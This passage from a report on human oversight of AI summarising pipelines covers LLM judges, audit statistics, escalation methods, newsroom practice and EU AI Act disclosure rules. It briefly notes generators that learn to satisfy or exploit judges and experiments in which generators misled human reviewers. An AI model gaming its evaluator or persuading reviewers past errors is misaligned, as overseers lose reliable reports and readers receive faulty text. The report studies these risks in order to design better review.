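None of this proves that the articles are wrong. *Quartz after the obituary* (Hobson, 2026) points out that volume is a poor guide to accuracy and that the AI-detection tools used on some of the articles can't establish how they were written. Neither account gives an error rate or describes Quartz's checks. Given the numbers, though, a human name on an article is weak evidence of careful review.

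### What makes review effective

Reviewers need to know what the source says before they read the summary. For the summarising service, a reviewer could read the report and write down its main findings and qualifications before opening the summary. This list would also help the reviewer notice omissions. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they decide before seeing its recommendation. The same step made Zhou's judge much harder to fool.

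Reviewers need time to check an answer against its source. Wen and colleagues' question-answering reviewers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which would take around a quarter of an hour to read in full. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to read the source and understand what they read. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the time people took hardly correlated directly with their accuracy, although slower workers did better once the analysis adjusted for other differences.

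The review should also be independent of the score, and the service can help by hiding the judge's number and comments until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. A reviewer who has already seen a score of 0.93 and a paragraph of praise is in much the same position as Irons and colleagues' third group.

Finally, reviewers must be able to stop publication easily, and they should be able to reject a summary without having to repair it. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. Overall accuracy did not suffer, because people also raised fewer false objections, but a publisher may care much more about missed errors.

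Sending rejected summaries back for rewording can undermine this authority, just as retries weaken an automated gate. If a reviewer has a 74% chance of catching an error at each independent reading, an error the generator never fixes has a 59% chance of getting through within three attempts. A reviewer who remembers the error would do better, but one who sees hundreds of summaries or shares the work with colleagues might not recognise it. A rejection should hold until someone confirms the error is gone.

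An operator can measure how well the review works by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 37 of 50, their catch rate is 74%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The planted errors should include missing findings as well as wrong numbers, because a test of only easy errors would overstate the catch rate. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the service needs a reliable way to remove it before the summary reaches subscribers.

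## When does human review remain necessary?

Human reviewers can do three different jobs. They can check each item before publication, which gives every reader some protection from errors the automated evaluator misses. They can audit a random sample to estimate how often errors get through. They can also set the standard the evaluator is meant to track, by deciding what counts as a good summary and labelling examples, and renew that standard when the pipeline changes.

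Suppose the summarising service publishes 200 summaries a day. Checking every item means reading all 200 alongside their reports, while an audit might cover 20. Setting the standard might take a week of labelling every few months and no daily work. Many arguments for keeping people in the pipeline support auditing or setting the standard, but not checking every item.

### What a random sample can show

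If a share p of summaries is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, after a clean audit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore puts the error rate below about 1%. At 20 checks a day, the service needs 15 days to reach 300. It publishes 3,000 summaries in that time, so nearly 30 of them could be wrong despite the clean result. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, or 150 days.

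These figures assume that auditors never miss an error. If they catch 74% of errors, like the people who had the full article in the science-news experiment, a clean result from 300 checks only puts the error rate below about 1.3%. They would need about 400 clean checks to put it below 1%.

An audit is a poor way to stop rare errors. If one summary in 1,000 has a serious error, the service publishes a faulty summary about every five days, but a daily sample of 20 includes one only about every 50 days. Reviewers never see about nine in ten of the faulty summaries.

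Audits are much better at catching a sudden change. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%, a daily sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad summary on the first day and an 87% chance within two days. Checking 60 on the first day would raise that day's chance to 95%, so it makes sense to audit more heavily just after an update.

The sample that auditors read has to be random. If they read only the summaries with the lowest scores, they will never see the errors in summaries that the judge rated highly. They can read more of the risky summaries if they weight the results by each group's share of what is published. Suppose 90% of published summaries passed the gate on the first try and 10% passed after several. Auditors check a random 300 from each group and find three errors among the first-try summaries and 30 among the rest. The error rate in the combined sample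 is 5.5%, but the estimated rate for everything published is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%.

### Combining human labels with a judge's verdicts

A judge can label every summary cheaply, and people can label a few accurately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two without inheriting the judge's bias. The operator takes the judge's average over the unchecked items and subtracts the judge's average error on the items that people checked:

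$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\text{average}(\text{judge})}_{\text{unchecked items}} - \underbrace{\text{average}(\text{judge} - \text{human})}_{\text{checked items}}$$

Suppose the service publishes 6,000 summaries in a month. A judge that is not used in the gate marks each one as sound or unsound, and people check a random 300. They find 285 sound and 15 unsound. The judge passes 294 of the same 300, because it misses 12 of the 15 unsound summaries and wrongly fails three sound ones. It passes 97% of the other 5,700.

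| Basis of the estimate | Share of summaries that are sound | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on the other 5,700 | 97% | 0.44 |
| People's verdicts on the 300 | 95% | 2.47 |
| Both, with the judge at full weight | 94% | 2.55 |
| Both, with the judge at the best weight | 94.6% | 2.36 |

The judge's margin of error is tiny because it reflects only sampling error, not the judge's bias. Giving the judge full weight makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness and corrects it by choosing the judge's weight from the data, and that weight is about 0.44 here.

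Even with the best weight, the judge saves few human labels. When there are many unchecked items, the share it can save is roughly the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. That share is about 9% here, although the judge agrees with people on 95% of summaries. Most of that agreement comes from passing good summaries, and the judge catches only three of the 15 bad ones.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between two systems. The researchers used six machine-translation datasets with existing human scores, so they could hide most of those scores and check their estimates against them. The 95% confidence intervals based on GEMBA alone, a scorer that uses a language model, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human scores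 contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

For comparisons like these, the saving depends on how well the scorer tracks differences between two outputs for the same input. At the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg measured for GPT-5, the saving would be only about 7%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi also found that human ratings give a more precise comparison when people rate both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the human-only estimates by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. To compare two prompts, the summarising service should therefore have people read both prompts' summaries of the same reports. With few labels, the standard version of the combined test can produce too many false positives, so the researchers offer a permutation test as a more reliable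 alternative.

### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much human labelling any correction of this kind can save. They consider items that are either right or wrong, with people labelling a random sample. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the generator's outputs, the squared correlation between the verdicts and the human labels can't exceed one half. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

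The service's example meets this condition, since 95% of the judge's verdicts and 95% of the summaries are correct. At best, 300 human labels could be worth 600, but they are worth about 330.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can agree with people often and still rank generators wrongly. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can overstate or understate a generator's accuracy by five percentage points. If it overstates one generator's accuracy and understates another's, it can rank them wrongly unless their true accuracies differ by more than ten points.

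In experiments with 2024 models, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the judge was clearly stronger than the model it assessed. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on any particular model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the proven limit rises to a factor of four. This can happen when an operator uses a cheap generator with a strong judge, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, finding a quotation in a report is easier than deciding which findings matter.

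### Sending uncertain items to people

Another way to save human effort is to trust the judge only when it is likely to be right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for choices between two texts, with a statistical guarantee that the judge will agree with people at least as often as the operator requires.

Jung and colleagues first need a reliable measure of the judge's confidence. They show the judge a few choices made by one person, ask for its verdict, and repeat this with examples from up to five people. If the verdicts differ, its confidence is low. They then test confidence thresholds on several hundred comparisons labelled by people, starting with the strictest. They lower the threshold until they can no longer rule out, with 90% confidence, that the judge disagrees with people too often, and they use the last threshold that passed.

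A cheap judge handles the comparisons on which its confidence is high and passes the rest to stronger judges. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of comparisons. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, as designed. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every comparison. When the only verdicts accepted were those to which GPT-4 assigned at least 90% probability, it met the target in 42% of runs.

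A publisher could send the remaining comparisons to people. With 200 decisions a day and the same coverage, judges would handle about 111 and people about 89. But a 90% target allows the judges to disagree with people on about 11 of the 111, which is too many if each disagreement could be a serious error. A 99% target would require at least 230 calibration comparisons above the threshold, with no disagreements among them.

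The items the system leaves to people are also harder for people to judge. On chatbot answers, an average of 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority when the system gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% when it did not. A single reviewer's decision on an uncertain item is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a publisher might want a second opinion on some of these items.

### When no program can check the text

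People must set the standard for any quality that a deterministic program can't check. For example, no program can decide whether a summary of a drug trial covers the findings that matter. Someone has to decide what a good summary must mention, and auditors have to find out whether the automated judge follows that standard. If errors are minor and the audited error rate is acceptable, nobody needs to read every summary.

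Automation is enough when a program can check the whole requirement, such as whether a table's rows add up to its total. People still need to decide whether the automated checks cover everything that matters, because in the programming experiments described earlier, incorrect programs passed basic tests that did not cover their faults.

When the generator and the judge make the same errors, people need to audit a random sample of outputs against the source. Escalating only doubtful cases to people helps little, because a judge that misreads a report in the same way as the generator may be confident in its verdict. In the monthly example, the judge rejected six of the 300 summaries. If people had reviewed only those six, they would have seen three of the 15 bad summaries. Adding more judges may not catch the other 12 if they share the misreading.

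An audit reveals a shared error but does not stop it from reaching readers. If the error is serious, people should review every item it could affect until the operator has a separate check for it. For example, if auditors find that the service often drops age limits, reviewers could read every summary of a report that contains an age limit.

### When the pipeline optimises against the judge

Statistical guarantees apply to the kind of items the operator sampled. A harder search or further training changes what the service publishes, so some guarantees survive only if people label new examples:

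| Method | What it assumes | After more optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit from a clean audit | A random sample of the texts in question | Holds for a new sample, but the old result expires |
| Human labels combined with a judge | Checked and unchecked items come from the same source, and the judge did not learn from the checked ones | Holds with new labels, but may save fewer of them |
| Escalation with an agreement target | New items resemble the calibration items | Can fail until the operator recalibrates on the pipeline's current output |

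A gate can reduce the amount of human review that combined estimates save, even when the estimates remain valid. If every published summary scores between 0.85 and 1, the scores may barely distinguish better summaries from worse ones, and their correlation with human verdicts falls.

Retries can break an escalation guarantee. In the earlier newsroom example, the share of published stories that were wrong rose from 3.6% with one try to 6.9% with ten. A 5% limit calibrated on first tries would hold with one try but fail with ten, even though the gate had not changed. The operator could instead calibrate on stories that had been through all ten tries, but would have to recalibrate if the generator learned to satisfy the judge.

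Jung and colleagues tested their method on answers from models missing from the calibration data, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for an ordinary change of model, but the test did not involve models trained to exploit the judges, so it is little evidence that the method would hold up under over-optimisation.

Dietz argues that people should revalidate the judge in every development cycle. She sets out four conditions for relying on a judge. The judge should be independent of the system it scores, and it should answer narrow questions instead of one overall verdict question. The evaluation should rest on human-made material that a model can't guess, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain. People should also keep supplying new judgements as systems change.

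The case for renewing human review is that developers can copy other safeguards, such as a panel of judges or a set of varied prompts, into the system and optimise against them. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of this argument, adds that judges from different model families still share training data. Developers can't install human judgement as a reusable part, so it stays outside the system.

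Developers can train a scorer on people's past judgements, and the experiments in which generators misled reviewers suggest that a generator can learn to persuade people too. New human labels stay independent only as long as nobody uses them to train or tune the pipeline, so once the service has acted on an audit, it needs a different sample for the next one.

Many services can spare the time to renew their set of human-labelled examples. If labelling a summary takes ten minutes, as it did for physicians in the healthcare example, labelling a new set of 300 takes 50 hours. A service that updates its generator every month would need less than a third of one person's working time. An operator who can't spare that time could update less often or search less extensively.

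### When models or inputs change

A better generator can make an old judge less useful. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank generators in exactly the wrong order when they are all better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Generator A gets the same 80 right and five more, and generator B gets the same 80 right and ten more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 correct answers and on 15 wrong ones. B scores only 90, because its ten extra correct answers count as errors.

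The example is extreme because it assumes that the judge makes every mistake the generators make. But it shows why an operator who upgrades the generator should not use an older judge to determine whether the upgrade helped.

Corrections for a judge's bias may also stop working. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction may not hold equally well for two models, which makes comparing them more fragile than estimating either one alone. A judge's verdicts alone can't separate bias from real quality, so *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends using a few trusted labels to test a correction's assumptions for each judge, task and suspected bias.

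Human review is also necessary when a service receives new kinds of input. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a judge's error rates to differ between parts of an evaluation set. A judge that works well on summaries of drug trials may be unreliable when the service starts summarising court rulings, so people should label some of the new summaries before the service relies on the judge's scores.

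After a change, the operator should renew the standard and temporarily audit more. If the new errors could be serious, people should check every item until the audit is large enough to justify less review. These steps are unnecessary if the change affects only something a program can fully check, such as date formats.

### When errors are costly or permanent

Costly errors are the strongest reason to check each item. Ignoring the cost of sound summaries that reviewers wrongly block, a check is worth paying for when

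$$p \times c \times L > R$$

where p is the chance of a serious error, c is the reviewer's chance of catching it, L is the loss if it reaches readers, and R is the cost of the check.

Suppose a ten-minute check of a summary costs $10 and reviewers catch 74% of errors. If one summary in 1,000 has a serious error, checking every summary is worthwhile only if such an error costs more than about $13,500. If one in 20 does, the threshold falls to about $270. Auditing a sample costs less than checking every summary and helps to estimate the rate of serious errors, so it can show whether full review is justified.

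The loss from an error depends on how much a correction can repair. A wrong festival date may do little harm if the outlet corrects it quickly, but a wrong drug dose could injure someone before anyone notices. Even human review may not be enough for errors that cannot be undone, because reviewers who catch 74% of errors still miss about one in four. The service could add a program that checks every dose against the source, or refuse to publish doses, as Redazione Zero does.

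### Can anyone review everything?

Reading 200 summaries a day at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, the work of more than four full-time reviewers. If one summary in 1,000 had a serious error, they would spend about 225 hours for each error they caught. Many small publishers could not afford this, and reviewers would find it hard to stay alert when errors are so rare.

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main protection against AI errors, but several people said this oversight was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI oversight at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the middle managers she asked to take on AI governance were already too busy with daily stories.

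Sannuta Raghu of Scroll, an Indian news site, said staff felt they had to check AI-assisted work much more closely than they otherwise would, which tired them. Scroll now limits how much of it each person is expected to review. A newsroom with such a limit has to delay or drop the remaining items, or publish them with less checking. Choosing among these options openly, according to risk, is safer than letting tired reviewers approve everything.

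Other managers want people to look for patterns across many items. James Fletcher of the BBC gave the example of a translation system that uses male pronouns too often, a bias that reviewers could detect across 10,000 articles but not in one. Kasper Lindskow of the Danish publisher JP/Politikens said this kind of oversight would become more necessary as AI takes on a larger role. For the summarising service, this oversight could mean tracking how often summaries mention side effects and reading a sample when the figure drops.

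Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, evaluates its chatbot every two weeks, and the chatbot's supplier also runs regular automated tests. Raghu has developed a system that labels each sentence of a story with its sources and context. These labels could shorten review by taking the reader straight to the evidence for a claim.

Sharma concludes that newsrooms should design systems that don't depend on people catching every error. The interviews explain why managers are changing their methods, but they give no error rates from before and after the changes, so they can't show which changes work. They support moving people from routine items to audits and standards, but they are weaker evidence for ending human review of every item when one mistake could cause serious harm.

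### Who answers for the text?

A publisher can be responsible for a text without reading it. Emilio Salmeri, for example, sets Redazione Zero's rules and decides on corrections, but he does not approve its stories. Accountability requires someone with the authority to stop the pipeline, correct its output and answer complaints.

European law gives organisations another reason to review individual texts. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on "matters of public interest" to disclose that they have done so. The wording quoted by Search Engine Journal, a trade site, exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises in dealing with crime are separately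 exempt.

The law therefore does not ban publishing without review. The law firm Paul, Weiss stresses that Article 50 requires transparency and does not restrict what people may use AI for. An outlet that skips review can comply with Article 50 by labelling the text. PPC Land, another trade site, reports that failing to label could bring a penalty of 3% of turnover.

The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on 20 July that cover the exemption. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they require substantive human review, and a material change by AI after sign-off cancels the exemption. They also define public interest broadly, to include public health and scientific developments open to public debate. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that publishes AI-generated market commentary without substantive editorial review.

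The summarising service's reports on drug trials could well fall within these rules if it publishes them to inform the public in the EU. If the service audits 20 of 200 summaries, the other 180 would probably need a label because nobody reviewed them. Sending an approved summary back through the refinement loop could also cancel the exemption, so the service should lock the text once an editor has signed it off.

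The duty falls on the organisation. The European Commission says in its FAQ that journalists and other employees working under the organisation's control are not separate deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system. The organisation also remains responsible when it uses freelancers.

Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who helped develop the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, told Sharma that she doubts the exemption will work well. She pointed out how easy it is to end up with an almost finished article without opening the citations. The guidelines require substantive review, but this will be hard to enforce if the only evidence is a name and a time.

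### Choosing the right kind of review

More than one row of this table can apply to the same pipeline, in which case the operator should follow the strictest.

| Condition | Check each item | Audit a random sample | Set or renew the standard | When automation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program can fully check the text | Only if errors are costly | Yes | Yes | For requirements that a program can fully check |
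| Generator and scorer share errors | If the shared error is serious | Yes, reading the source | Yes | When a separate check reliably catches the shared error |
| The search is hard, or the pipeline reuses the scorer | Only if errors are costly | Yes, using the texts it publishes | In every development cycle | Between cycles, if new human labels show that quality has held up |
| Models or inputs have changed | Temporarily, if new errors could be serious | Yes, with a larger sample at first | Yes | When the change affects only what a program can fully check |
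| Errors are costly or irreversible | Yes | Yes, to measure what reviewers miss | Yes | When the expected loss is lower than the cost of review |
| Someone must answer for the text | If the outlet relies on the EU exemption | Yes, for text that nobody reviews | Yes, with a named person in charge | When the outlet labels the text and can quickly correct or withdraw it |
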